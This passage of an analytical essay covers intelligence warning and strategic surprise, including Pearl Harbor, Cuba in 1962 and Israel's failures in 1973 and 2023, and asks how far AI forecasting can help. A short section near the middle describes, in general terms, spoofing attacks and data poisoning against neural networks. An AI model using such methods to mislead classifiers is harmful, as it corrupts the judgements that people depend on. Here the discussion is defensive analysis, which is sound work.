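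Research on weather warnings gives firmer evidence about how the public responds to false alarms, though not about how cabinets do. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to comply with later warnings. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, finds that one false alarm usually does little harm if people understand why it happened, but that warnings with a high share of false alarms prompt less action over time. Yet American forecasters accept a high share. About 75 per cent of US tornado warnings are false, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). That is still well below the 96 per cent in the model above, and sheltering in a cellar is far less disruptive than mobilising an army.

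Davis lists officials' memory of past false alarms, along with the cost of defensive measures that may prove "unnecessary", among the reasons they delay. A service can reduce F by explaining what it saw and why no attack followed. It can also start with minor measures, such as cancelling a weekend's leave, which few people will resent if the alarm proves false.

### A model that would have warned of Pearl Harbor

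On 27 November 1941 the US Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make a "sudden aggressive move in any direction". Navy analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on Malaya. Yet Rear Admiral Claude Bloch had told his superiors eleven months earlier that a war would probably begin with an air strike on Pearl Harbor, and American war games had often opened with one. Copple writes that the Navy withheld its war warning from Army intelligence in Hawaii, along with its discovery that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. The two commanders there, Admiral Kimmel and General Short, waited for clearer evidence. On 7 December, about an hour before the attack, radar operators saw aircraft approaching, and the lieutenant on duty assumed they were American bombers.

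Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* takes the decision that naval analysts in Washington faced and works it through with a model in four parts:

1. The crisis definition part holds the probabilities of what the adversary intends. Here these concern which of six targets Japan's aircraft carriers would attack next, and whether they had orders to go there at once.
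2. The inference part uses each new signal to estimate where the carriers are now, and revises the estimate of their target.
3. The basic warning part projects their movements forward, to give the chance that they will come within striking range of each target by each date.
4. The disutility part compares the expected cost of an alert now with that of waiting for more signals.

In late November, talks between the United States and Japan broke down, and a report described Japanese task forces gathering in the South China Sea and the Mandates, a group of Pacific islands under Japanese rule. This news raised the model's probability that the carriers' target was Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, from 6.2 to 9.5 per cent. The probability for Manila Bay in the Philippines rose from 55.3 to 85.5 per cent, while Thailand's fell from 17.6 to 1.6 per cent. Naval analysts at the time continued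 to name Thailand, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies as the most likely targets.

From 27 November, American listening stations heard nothing from the carriers, and the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that they were still in their home ports. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat every silent half-day as evidence of where the carriers were. They put the chance of silence at 0.8 if the carriers were in home waters or far out in the open Pacific, 0.5 if they were near one of the six targets, and 0.2 if they were near the Mandates, where American analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. These figures assume that at least one of the two listening stations was working.

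Silence was evidence that the carriers were not near the Philippines, but it could not show whether they were in port or in the open Pacific, because it was equally likely in both cases. Each silent half-day multiplied the odds of the open ocean over a position near Manila by 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5), and four of them multiplied the odds by about 6.6. Carriers with orders to hurry to Manila would soon have arrived there, so the longer the silence lasted, the more likely it became that they were either waiting in port for a later attack on Manila or crossing the empty ocean towards Oahu. Naval Intelligence settled on the home ports without giving the other possibilities enough thought.

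The model probably counts the silence too many times. A fleet ordered to stay off the radio will be silent on both Monday and Tuesday, so many silent half-days may reflect a single order. Schweitzer's office dealt with missing evidence more simply. When it seemed necessary, the office asked its analysts how likely they would have been to see only these events if each hypothesis were true.

Even after ten days of silence, the model put the chance of an attack on Oahu within the following week at only 2.5 per cent. It still produced an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the chance was too small to show on the graph. It did so because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from an unexpected attack on Oahu, which makes the simple threshold 0.001 per cent. They set the loss at Manila Bay at a tenth of the loss at Oahu.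 Multiplying each loss by the late-November probability gives an expected loss of 0.095 for Oahu and 0.086 for Manila Bay, so the expected loss was slightly greater for Oahu even though an attack there was less likely.

The alert did not come earlier because waiting had some value. American commanders wanted to postpone war until they had reinforced the Philippines, so the model discounts costs by 1.5 per cent for each day they are delayed. It also assumes that the fleet at Pearl Harbor needed two days' notice and that more notice would have brought no further benefit.

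The date of 2 December is therefore poor evidence that the method would have worked in 1941. Blum and Paté-Cornell chose the costs and lead times themselves and write that only their "sense of history" justifies them. They searched the papers of senior officials and found no discussion of how the cost of an alert compared with the losses from an attack. If the alert had cost a twentieth of the loss, the simple threshold would have been 5 per cent, about twice the model's highest forecast for Oahu up to a week ahead.

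Blum and Paté-Cornell also built the model knowing what had happened. The Army study from which they took Japan's possible objectives did not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu because this and other reports had warned that Japan might act "unpredictably", and one of these reports clearly meant an attack on the Pacific Fleet. That is a reasonable reading, but an analyst in 1941 could have left Oahu off the list, and then no amount of silence would have raised the probability of an attack there. They accept that their model cannot detect wrong starting probabilities.

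The model also assumes that the attack will come sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never false. This limits how far the example applies to other crises. The assumption was a fair approximation in December 1941, when American leaders thought war with Japan was inevitable, but it would be a bad one for the border example, where the four divisions may withdraw without attacking.

The exercise shows that the American commanders had not settled how much worse a raid would be than lost training. Two of them had written in March 1941 that a sudden raid on Oahu could cripple the fleet for a long time, and officers knew that sending the ships to sea would disrupt training. Whether they judged the raid ten times as bad as the lost training or 100,000 times as bad, almost any plausible answer would have justified acting when the probability of attack was far below certainty.

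### Could leaders fix the costs in advance?

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue that such questions will matter more as machines get better at forecasting. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as the chance of an attack, and judgement means deciding how much each outcome matters. In the threshold rule, p is a prediction, while C and L are judgements.

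Their argument comes from economics. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Similarly, cheaper predictions increase the demand for judgement, because each prediction is useless until someone decides what is at stake. An intelligence service that once made a few forecasts a week can now buy 200 a day, and it needs a threshold for each one it might act on.

Goldfarb and Lindsay concede an important exception for decisions where people can state precisely, beforehand, which conditions call for which action. One human judgement can then cover many cases, and a machine can apply it. They expect this in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. They think people and machines should share intelligence tasks, because the data are plentiful but the judgement is difficult. Warning of surprise attack may be harder than that, since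 a service can have millions of satellite images but hardly any examples of past attacks.

Leaders could try to use the exception for warning. Before any crisis, a cabinet would agree on a table like the one above, with a cost, an averted loss and a threshold for each measure. The program would then issue the warning, or even the order, whenever its estimate passed the threshold. This seems quite feasible for cancelling leave or moving a satellite, because mistakes do little harm and the costs change little from year to year. It would also make leaders decide while they are calm what they are willing to risk, and stop them from quietly raising the threshold when a warning is inconvenient.

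Full mobilisation is a harder case because its cost depends on the circumstances. In the 1950s Israel's leader, David Ben-Gurion, declined to act on a threat of invasion from Jordan. He told his ministers that calling up the reserves would be very expensive and could exhaust the country without a shot being fired. Oren thinks he was right, but that the same reasoning left Israel badly prepared in 1973. A threshold set in one of those crises could have been badly wrong in the other.

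The rule p > C ÷ L assumes that an attack is equally likely whether or not the government acts, but mobilisation may deter the neighbour or frighten it into striking first. A fixed table would need a separate estimate of the neighbour's reaction to each measure, and that reaction might depend on what diplomats had said the day before.

Some of these difficulties do not require human judgement, however. How much output a country loses when its reservists leave work and how a neighbour usually reacts to a call-up are factual questions. A program could estimate both and revise the table every day. A large part of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement is therefore more prediction. The rest is a question of value, such as how many deaths a government would risk to avoid a costly mobilisation. Someone has to answer that question, but they can do so in advance.

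Goldfarb and Lindsay would reply that war produces too many unforeseen situations for such answers to hold. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they warn that clear judgement and good data may both be missing in war. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, also argues that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but that nobody can rely on it for judgement. This objection is strong for an unprecedented crisis but weaker for an exercise held on the same frontier every September, because leaders have had years to think about what they would do.

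Oren tentatively suggests a compromise in which leaders would adopt the machine's assessment "unless convincing counterarguments prevail". This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which an analyst has to convince a minister that war is coming. Oren doubts that any algorithm would have been compelling enough to override human judgement in 1973, and concludes that assessing such dangers is too important to leave to machines.

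Whether the compromise would help depends on how well people can tell a true alarm from a false one. Suppose that analysts examine each of the 2,088 alarms from the first example and overturn nine in ten of the false ones, but also two in ten of the true ones. That leaves 200 false alarms and 72 true ones, so the chance of attack after a surviving alarm is 26 per cent instead of 4.3 per cent. False alarms fall from one a year to about one in ten years, but the service misses 28 attacks in every 100 instead of 10.

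If the loss is 10 times the cost of an alert, this is a clear improvement. Alarms that the government should have ignored are now worth acting on, because 26 per cent is well above the 10 per cent threshold. If the loss is more than about 100 times the cost, the government would do better to forbid rebuttals and act on every alarm, since the losses from the 18 extra missed attacks would exceed the cost of acting on all the false alarms the analysts prevented.

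Oren's rule would also need a provision for weeks when the model raises no alarm. In those weeks the default would be to assume peace, and an analyst worried about requisitioned railway wagons would have to produce convincing counterarguments. The model misses one attack in ten, and in those cases the rule would make it harder for anyone else to give warning.

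## Hidden intentions, deception and attacks without precedent

An enemy who knows roughly what the other side watches will try to plan an attack that its models will miss. Joel Brenner, who headed American counterintelligence policy under three directors of national intelligence, has made the strongest recent case that AI cannot overcome this problem. In his *International Security* article, Brenner argues that AI "will not eliminate strategic surprises". He repeated the case for general readers in an April essay, *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026).

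Brenner wants governments to adopt AI as fast as they can and objects only to the hope that it will end surprise. He argues that intelligence services lack data on closed states, that enemies plant false data, that the past is a poor guide to an unprecedented attack, that the future is not yet determined, and that opponents react to one another. Human analysts face all these difficulties too, so the arguments favour people over algorithms only where a difficulty is worse for a machine.

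### Evidence that never arrives

Brenner's example of a closed state is North Korea, where collecting intelligence remains difficult however much data a service has about other places. Laws and secrecy rules also keep algorithms from using data that their own government holds. But a government can change those rules, and North Korea is just as closed to human analysts.

Sherman Kent (1964), who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, distinguished in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* between facts that somebody knows and facts that nobody knows yet. For example, some Soviet official knew exactly how many Bison bombers the Soviet air force had, while the CIA had to estimate the number. Better collection can supply facts of this kind, and AI can help by extracting more from each photograph, but neither can supply a decision that a foreign government has not made.

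Sometimes a government creates the gap itself. Before the missile crisis of October 1962, the United States made fewer and more cautious U-2 spy flights over Cuba. It did not stop them, although Brenner writes that it flew none for 38 days before the crisis because officials disagreed about the danger. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, describes a meeting on 10 September at which senior officials replaced one long flight with four short ones, two entirely over international waters. The CIA launched a U-2 only if it expected clouds to cover less than a quarter of the sky, so it now needed four spells of good weather in the hurricane season.

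From 5 to 26 September, only one flight took off, and its photographs were useless. The CIA's director, John McCone, listed every flight in a paper of February 1963, *Memorandum from McCone, February 27*, and blamed the delay solely on the weather. Holland's explanation is more convincing, because the political limits had multiplied the number of clear days the CIA needed. An image-recognition program would have been no use until the plane photographed the missile sites in western Cuba on 14 October.

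### The CIA's forecast for Cuba

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), that Soviet weapons were in Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They recognised that medium-range missiles there would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base was more likely and that either one would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

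Brenner blames this error on both the missing photographs and reliance on history, and thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to repeat it. The lack of photographs probably made little difference to the estimate. Holland reports that recognisable missile equipment reached the area of San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, only on 17 or 18 September, a day or two before the agencies issued the estimate. The flight restrictions mainly delayed the discovery afterwards.

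Reliance on history did contribute to the failure. Kent recalled that the analysts had no direct evidence, so they inferred from Soviet leaders' caution in earlier crises that those leaders would not take such a risk. The analysts missed the decision, he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He thought that no method could reliably predict an enemy's dramatically wrong decisions, and he considered the "programmer" and his computer about as attractive an alternative as the medicine man.

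Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a reassessment for the CIA's journal, faults the analysts for assuming, apparently without ever testing it, that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. They were right that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, but he calculated that if the missiles were already working when the Americans found out, the Americans would not act. Kent admitted that the analysts had not considered whether the Soviets might see long-range missiles as a still stronger deterrent.

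The U-2 flight of 29 August found eight anti-aircraft missile sites under construction in western Cuba. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his cables, McCone concluded that such costly defences made sense only if they were there to hide ballistic missiles. He sent warnings from his honeymoon in France, but the Board of National Estimates replied that other explanations were more reasonable. The Board had some grounds for this, since Moscow had sent the same anti-aircraft missiles to other friendly countries. McCone countered in one cable, which he quoted in *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, that Cuba's defences seemed to exceed those of most Soviet satellites.

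McCone was right, but he was also a fierce anti-communist who had recently proposed faking a provocation at the American base in Guantánamo to justify overthrowing Castro. His one correct guess is weak evidence that his way of reasoning works in general, because he was inclined to suspect the worst.

A program might have done better than the Board, because a statistical model can give a probability above zero to something that has never happened. Suppose that Moscow had passed up ten earlier chances to station such missiles with an ally. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, adds one to the number of times the event has happened and divides by the number of chances plus two. The result is (0 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 8 per cent. That would have been a good reason to photograph western Cuba, though not to invade it. But the formula gives the same 8 per cent to everything else Moscow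 had passed up ten times, so an intelligence service would still have to decide which of these possibilities justified a reconnaissance flight.

A language model is also less tied to precedent than Brenner suggests, because its training text includes war plans, novels and speculation as well as history. If asked how Moscow might protect Castro, it could list nuclear missiles as well as anti-aircraft guns and work out what each would look like from the air. It could also recalculate its probabilities after every new item of intelligence. Kent's colleagues produced 50 to 80 estimates a year while about ten thousand items of current intelligence came in, and they reopened an estimate only when they had firm evidence of a significant change.

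A program would have had little evidence at first. Of more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba over six months, the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to the missiles, and Kent thought two or three of those should have caught the analysts' attention. None of the eight arrived before the estimate. Later reports of suspicious activity west of Havana were too unreliable to publish, but the CIA still used them to choose the route of the 14 October flight. A program that passed such weak evidence to the people planning flights would have been useful.

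An analyst with an unpopular hypothesis has to defend it in meetings. Kent believed that even if McCone had been in Washington, he would have faced the whole Intelligence Board and the president's four leading experts on the Soviet Union. A program can keep a hypothesis at 5 per cent for months without this pressure. But the people who build and buy the program have careers to protect, and a company that fears losing its contract after a false alarm may adjust the program to raise fewer false alarms.

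Brenner expects rival AI systems inside one government to produce conflicting assessments, and warns that a consensus among them would make surprise more likely. Ten copies of a model that rates Soviet leaders as cautious would all give the same assessment, much as the Board's experts did.

### An attack nobody has ever launched

The Soviet deployment of missiles in Cuba was new, but analysts could compare it with earlier Cold War crises. No country has ever launched a pre-emptive nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. Engineers can train a program to recognise a missile launch because rival powers test missiles. But the engineers have no examples of what a government does in the weeks before it orders a first strike, which is also why nobody could check the KGB's 40,000 weights.

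The absence of such an attack since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, is consistent with very different levels of risk. If the chance of an attack had been 0.1 per cent every year, the world would have had a 93 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 3.8 per cent a year, it would still have had about a 5 per cent chance. No method of analysis can derive a precise risk from 77 years without such an attack.

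Developers can generate synthetic data, which are artificial examples with the statistical properties of real ones. Brenner objects that these only mimic the past. A nuclear first strike has no precedent, so the designers would have to invent the enemy's behaviour, and a program trained on the result would consistently reproduce their assumptions. A war game among experts has the same weakness, though the players can at least argue about the assumptions as they play.

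Machines also have their own problem with new situations. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that systems built from fixed if-then rules can be very reliable in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones, because they can only follow the rules they have. They also judged that machine learning was too immature at the time to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved enormously since then, and current language models cope with unfamiliar situations much better than rule-based systems do, but no test can yet show how well they would recognise preparations for a first strike.

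### Handel's paradox

Khrushchev's gamble seemed too dangerous to be likely. Michael Handel, a scholar at the US Naval War College, thought risky attacks succeed for this reason. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, calls this the risk paradox: the greater the risk of an operation, "the less likely it seems and the less risky it becomes".

The paradox arises because defenders who consider a plan mad are less likely to be on alert for it. Suppose that a raid would succeed one time in ten against an alert garrison and eight times in ten against one that suspects nothing. Suppose also that the garrison has a 70 per cent chance of being alert if the defenders take the plan seriously, but only a 10 per cent chance if they consider it mad. The raid then has a 31 per cent chance of success if they take the plan seriously and a 73 per cent chance if they consider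 it mad.

According to Wirtz, plans that depend on surprise appeal mostly to the weaker side, which has little hope of winning a long war. The stronger side imagines the enemy fighting its forces while they are on alert, and concludes that the enemy would lose. At Pearl Harbor, Japan apparently lost few aircraft in the first wave, but it had lost 29 by the time the second wave left about two hours later. Thomas Schelling thought the attack was hardly reckless, given that Japan had decided on war. He wrote of a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

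An analyst can correctly judge a plan foolish and still wrongly expect the enemy to reject it. In his lecture *Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz gives the example of the Tet Offensive, which the North Vietnamese hoped would set off a revolt in the South. Most American analysts dismissed reports of this aim because they knew that southerners would not rebel, but the offensive came anyway. Khrushchev likewise put missiles in Cuba even though his own advisers had told him repeatedly that the American reaction would wipe out any gains.

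Wirtz observes that Handel never fully explained how victims contribute to their own surprise. The theory is also based on reckless plans that leaders carried out, with little attention to the many they must have dropped. It explains why defenders may ignore a mad plan, but they cannot use it to work out which one to expect.

Brenner writes that developers can train AI to consider the paradox but that AI cannot make it disappear. He is right, because defenders who guard against one strange attack leave the enemy free to choose another. A program could still help by estimating the result of each possible attack twice, once against alert defenders and once against none. The largest differences would show where complacency is most dangerous. Brenner thinks AI is good at working out how best to deploy limited forces against possible attacks. Training text might bias a language model toward the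 same assumption that leaders avoid reckless attacks, but the service could correct for this by requiring both estimates for every plan.

The paradox is therefore a problem for any forecaster, though perhaps less so for a machine. Leaders are a separate obstacle. Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that major failures of attack warning come mainly from leaders' psychology, not from analysts' failure to detect the relevant data. Brenner gives the recent example of President Trump, who was certain that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. A better forecast might not have changed his mind.

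### Planted data and fooled sensors

Algorithms have given deceivers some new methods, and Horowitz and colleagues describe two. In a spoofing attack, the enemy feeds a neural network data designed to make it give a wrong identification with high confidence. In data poisoning, the enemy tampers with the examples a program learns from so that it learns the wrong thing. When they wrote in 2019, there was no complete defence against spoofing, though training a network on spoofed data helped somewhat.

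These methods are a problem for machines in particular. A person may still recognize a tank whose paint pattern makes a program classify it as a truck. The enemy may also be able to steal or imitate the program and test disguises on his copy until one works, which he cannot do with an analyst. Brenner also points to mass-produced disinformation and deepfakes, which can fool analysts as well.

The best reply is that a deceiver now has to fool more sensors at once. If he has an even chance of fooling each of five independent sensors, he has only about a 3 per cent chance of fooling all of them. The Soviet operation in Cuba shows how one neglected sensor can expose a deception. Planners named the operation Anadyr, after a town in Siberia, and issued winter clothing to some units so that even they would not guess where they were going (Heitchue, 2022). The secrecy worked well until a U-2 reconnaissance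 plane flew over the missile sites, which the Soviets had not tried to hide from the air.

But the sensors may not be independent. If a service's radar, cameras and listening posts all feed one program, an enemy may need to fool only that program. A deceiver also doesn't need to hide an attack completely. Grabo points out that the Germans fully expected the Allied landing in France in 1944, and could have had hours of warning that the fleet was on its way. Deception about the details still gave the Allies tactical surprise at Normandy.

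### When exercises become normal

An enemy can also deceive without faking anything that sensors detect. It can repeatedly send real troops to the frontier, let the other side photograph them and then withdraw them. After several such exercises, a build-up looks normal. Egypt used repeated exercises to do this before its attack in October 1973.

The likelihood ratio, the number by which a sign multiplies the odds of attack, shows the effect. Suppose the neighbour in the border example would mass troops in September before nine out of ten attacks, but has done so in only one of the last 20 peaceful Septembers, or 5 per cent. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18. If the chance of an attack in any September is one in 50 before anyone looks at the frontier, seeing the troops raises it to 27 per cent under Bayes' rule.

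The neighbour then starts to hold an exercise every September. The program adds each peaceful one to its records and recalculates the ratio, while the starting chance stays at one in 50:

| Exercises held | Peaceful Septembers with a build-up | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack at the next build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 18 | 27 per cent |
| 1 | 2 of 21 | 9.5 | 16 per cent |
| 3 | 4 of 23 | 5.2 | 9.6 per cent |
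| 5 | 6 of 25 | 3.8 | 7.1 per cent |
| 10 | 11 of 30 | 2.5 | 4.8 per cent |

The earlier table of measures set the threshold for full mobilisation at a 10 per cent chance of attack. After three exercises, the same build-up no longer justifies mobilising. A program that uses only the last five years of data is even easier to mislead. After five exercises, every peaceful September in its data includes a build-up, so its ratio falls to 0.9 and its estimated chance of attack to 1.8 per cent. Because the ratio is now below 1, the arrival of four divisions slightly lowers the program's estimate.

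The program wrongly assumes that the frequency of exercises, like the frequency of rain, is outside the neighbour's control. Its arithmetic is correct, and its lower estimates would be right if the exercises were innocent. People also get used to exercises, but while nobody can inspect the ratio in an officer's head, an intelligence service can open the program, see that the ratio has fallen from 18 to 2.5 and ask whether the neighbour intended that.

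The service can also give more weight to signs that are disruptive to stage. Requisitioning civilian railway wagons every September would disrupt a country's own trade, so its army may leave this out of its exercises. If requisitioning is still four times as likely before an attack, seeing it after ten exercises raises the chance of attack from 4.8 to 17 per cent, high enough to mobilise again. An enemy who knows that the service watches the wagons could move his supplies by road instead, so the service has good reason to keep its list of indicators secret and change it from time to time.

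### Decisions nobody has made

Soviet leaders had decided to put missiles in Cuba months before the American estimate, so the analysts were trying to discover a secret. In other cases there is no secret to discover, because the government has not yet decided or will later change its mind. To show how plans change, Kent suggested asking someone about their plans for next year's holiday, writing down the answer and asking again a year later.

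Brenner takes this argument further. He holds that the future is not determined, and he cites the meteorologist who named the "butterfly effect" and concluded that precise forecasts of the distant future were impossible. Politics is even harder to predict than weather, and Brenner calls its future "not amenable to probabilistic quantification".

That conclusion is too strong. Neither analysts nor programs can be certain about a future that is still undecided, but both can give useful probabilities, as the Metaculus tournaments show. Brenner argues that even an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a machine with human thought and emotion but more power than any human brain, would have a point of view and so could be surprised. He is probably right, but an intelligence service choosing between forecasters needs to know which would be surprised less often.

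### Warnings that prevent the attack

Brenner observes that carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, but governments react to each other's moves, so a warning can deter an attack and then look like a false alarm. Grabo thought such successes could rarely be proved.

A program that learns from past warnings learns from a misleading record, because a correct warning can lead a government to deter the attack. Imagine 100 crises, in 20 of which the neighbour intends to attack. The intelligence service warns its government in 16 of those 20 and in 14 of the other 80. The government mobilises after every warning, which deters half of the 16 attacks. The record will then contain 30 warnings, only eight of them followed by an attack, so the warnings will appear to have been right 27 per cent of the time, although they were right about the neighbour's intentions 53 per cent of the time. The service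 will also appear to have warned of only eight of 12 attacks, when it had detected 16 of 20.

Training a program on the historical record may distort the best indicators most. Suppose a government always mobilises when it sees a neighbour's ammunition trains, and the neighbour always backs down in response. In the record, ammunition trains never come before a war, so a program trained on it to predict war would treat them as a sign of peace. If the government then trusted the program and stopped mobilising, the neighbour would attack the next time it sent ammunition trains. The opposite error is also possible, because if mobilising frightens the neighbour into attacking, the warning will be recorded as correct.

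Developers can reduce the problem by recording what the government did after each warning, so that the program can compare crises in which the government mobilised with similar ones in which it did not. But the government may have acted every time the most alarming signs appeared, leaving no crisis for comparison. Developers can also train the program to predict whether the enemy planned an attack rather than whether one happened. This requires evidence from captured plans, defectors or opened archives, which may take decades to appear and may never establish what a leader would have done.

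Human analysts learn from the same distorted record, but one who knows a case well can still argue that the neighbour backed down because the reserves were mobilised. A language model given the full history could make that argument too. The danger is greatest for a statistical program whose data on each crisis include only the warning and whether war followed.

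## Two Israeli surprises, October 1973 and October 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and Hamas attacked it from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Both attacks came on Jewish holidays, and both times Israeli military intelligence had strong evidence that the enemy was preparing. Israel had far more surveillance technology in 2023 than in 1973, so comparing the two cases helps show which failures better technology can prevent.

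### Why an Egyptian attack seemed unlikely in 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. In late September 1973, King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria's army was ready for war. Egypt massed troops, guns and bridging equipment along the Suez Canal, which separated its army from the Israelis in Sinai. Air photographs taken on 4 October showed an Egyptian force larger than any Israel had seen there. That night the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria.

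On 5 October military intelligence listed many of these signs and still judged the probability of an Egyptian attack to be "low". It relied on a theory, known in Israel as the "concept", that Egypt would not try to retake Sinai until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, notes that Major General Eliyahu Zeira, the head of military intelligence, argued forcefully for the concept. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry after the war, named the concept as the root of the failure.

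The concept had once been a fair reading of good intelligence, because Egypt's leaders had wanted the aircraft before going to war. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without them. His army would cross the canal and stay within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles, so it did not need to destroy the Israeli air force. Israeli officers who still believed in the concept had to explain the guns and bridges as part of an exercise.

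Egypt encouraged that explanation by announcing an exercise that would end on 7 October and by repeatedly calling up and releasing reservists during the year. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, argued in two papers that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior kept them out of the command's reports. Zeira's standing was also high because he had called war unlikely in the spring, when the army prepared for an attack that did not come.

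Israeli leaders also thought they had a safeguard. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) notes that military intelligence had a high opinion of its ability to warn, partly because of secret "special means" that senior ministers and officers knew about. These were listening devices, and Zeira reportedly kept them off for most of the crisis while his superiors believed they were working.

In the early hours of 6 October 1973, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service reported from London that a well-placed Egyptian source expected war that day. The government began mobilising the reserves that morning, but they needed roughly two days to mobilise, and the attack began at about two that afternoon.

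### What Israel knew about Hamas's plan

The 2023 attack was much larger than anything the army had prepared for on the Gaza border. By the military's count, reported by JNS, some 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches in the fence under cover of 3,889 rockets. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack had involved several dozen attackers at six to eight points, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*.

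Israeli intelligence had obtained an outline of Hamas's plan in 2018 and a detailed version in the spring of 2022. It code-named the plan Jericho Wall. The 40-page document described how drones would knock out the border cameras before gunmen attacked military bases and villages on a Sabbath or Jewish holiday. In July 2022 the Gaza Division's intelligence officer told senior officers that such an invasion was "the gravest threat" they faced. But most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the forces Hamas hoped to build, not an operation it could soon carry out.

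A sergeant known as V. in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence corps, disagreed. In July 2023 she reported that battalions of Hamas's elite force were drilling twice a week, apparently in preparation for seizing Israeli villages. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." Shortly before the attack, V. warned again that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper". Ynetnews reports that only two or three fairly junior people in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

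Soldiers who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women, saw much the same thing. They reported that Hamas was flying drones along the fence every day and practising attacks on replicas of a tank and an observation post. Stein (2024) finds in *Bringing Politics Back In* that senior intelligence officers dismissed these reports too.

A human source in Gaza warned Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, of an attack planned for the week after Yom Kippur, which fell in late September. Shin Bet managers did not pass the report up, reasoning that "if this really nears implementation, we'll receive additional intelligence". Egyptian officials say they also warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that Hamas was planning something big, but his office denies it.

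About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Hamas had done this in earlier exercises, so senior officers on a call before dawn concluded that this was probably another exercise. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, had rejected a request for an assessment meeting, according to a press report summarised by Israel National News. The air force had noticed irregular activity in Gaza and told military intelligence, but Israel Hayom (2025) reports that nobody told the air force about the SIM cards. The offices of Netanyahu and his defence minister received word during the night, but their military secretaries did not wake them.

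### What Israel no longer heard

Israel could have known more. Hanauer and Connell list several cuts that followed from giving Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank priority over Gaza:

- In 2021 Unit 8200 reduced its staff on Gaza and stopped covering it at night and at weekends.
- The unit stopped intercepting Hamas's walkie-talkies because it considered this a waste of effort. Attackers carried such radios on 7 October.
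- In December 2021 the military closed Hatzav, the unit that read Arabic social media and news.
- Shin Bet had fewer human sources than ever, since Israel had withdrawn from Gaza in 2005 and Hamas had taken control in 2007.

The army relied instead on a barrier that had cost about $1.5 billion. It had a six-metre wall, motion sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, which in theory reduced the number of soldiers needed. Even if everything had worked, the sensors would have given only a few minutes' notice. Hamas had studied the sensors and destroyed them or cut their power at the start of the attack. Three battalions were guarding the Gaza border that morning, while 35 were in the West Bank.

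There is less public evidence about automated processing. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 at the time, was enthusiastic about AI and had written a book about how people and machines could work together. The most specific criticism comes from Roni Numa, a retired general whom the army's chief of staff appointed to investigate the handling of Jericho Wall. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Numa says he was shocked to find "very serious people" in the units who believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. He thinks the work needs someone who knows the culture and can interpret what is said.

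Numa did not name the units, say how many listeners the software had replaced, or give an example of a warning it had missed or garbled. His remarks are good evidence of an attitude, but they do not show that automated transcription caused the failure.

### Four explanations for 2023

All the explanations rest on incomplete inquiries. The military published a summary of its own investigations in February 2025. In November a committee under another retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of them and found most inadequate. The Jewish Chronicle reports that the committee gave only ten its top rating. Neither Turgeman nor Numa had a mandate to examine political leaders. The Office of the State Comptroller (2025) says that an interim order delayed its audits by about 15 months. Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis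 ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

One explanation for the 2023 failure, included in the military's 2025 findings, is that Israel relied too much on technological surveillance. The Center for Israel Education points out that three of the other findings, on underestimating the enemy, missing warning signs and being unprepared, matched the Agranat Commission's findings on 1973, while the one on surveillance did not. This suggests that technology made the second failure different, but that Israel could fail in the other ways without it.

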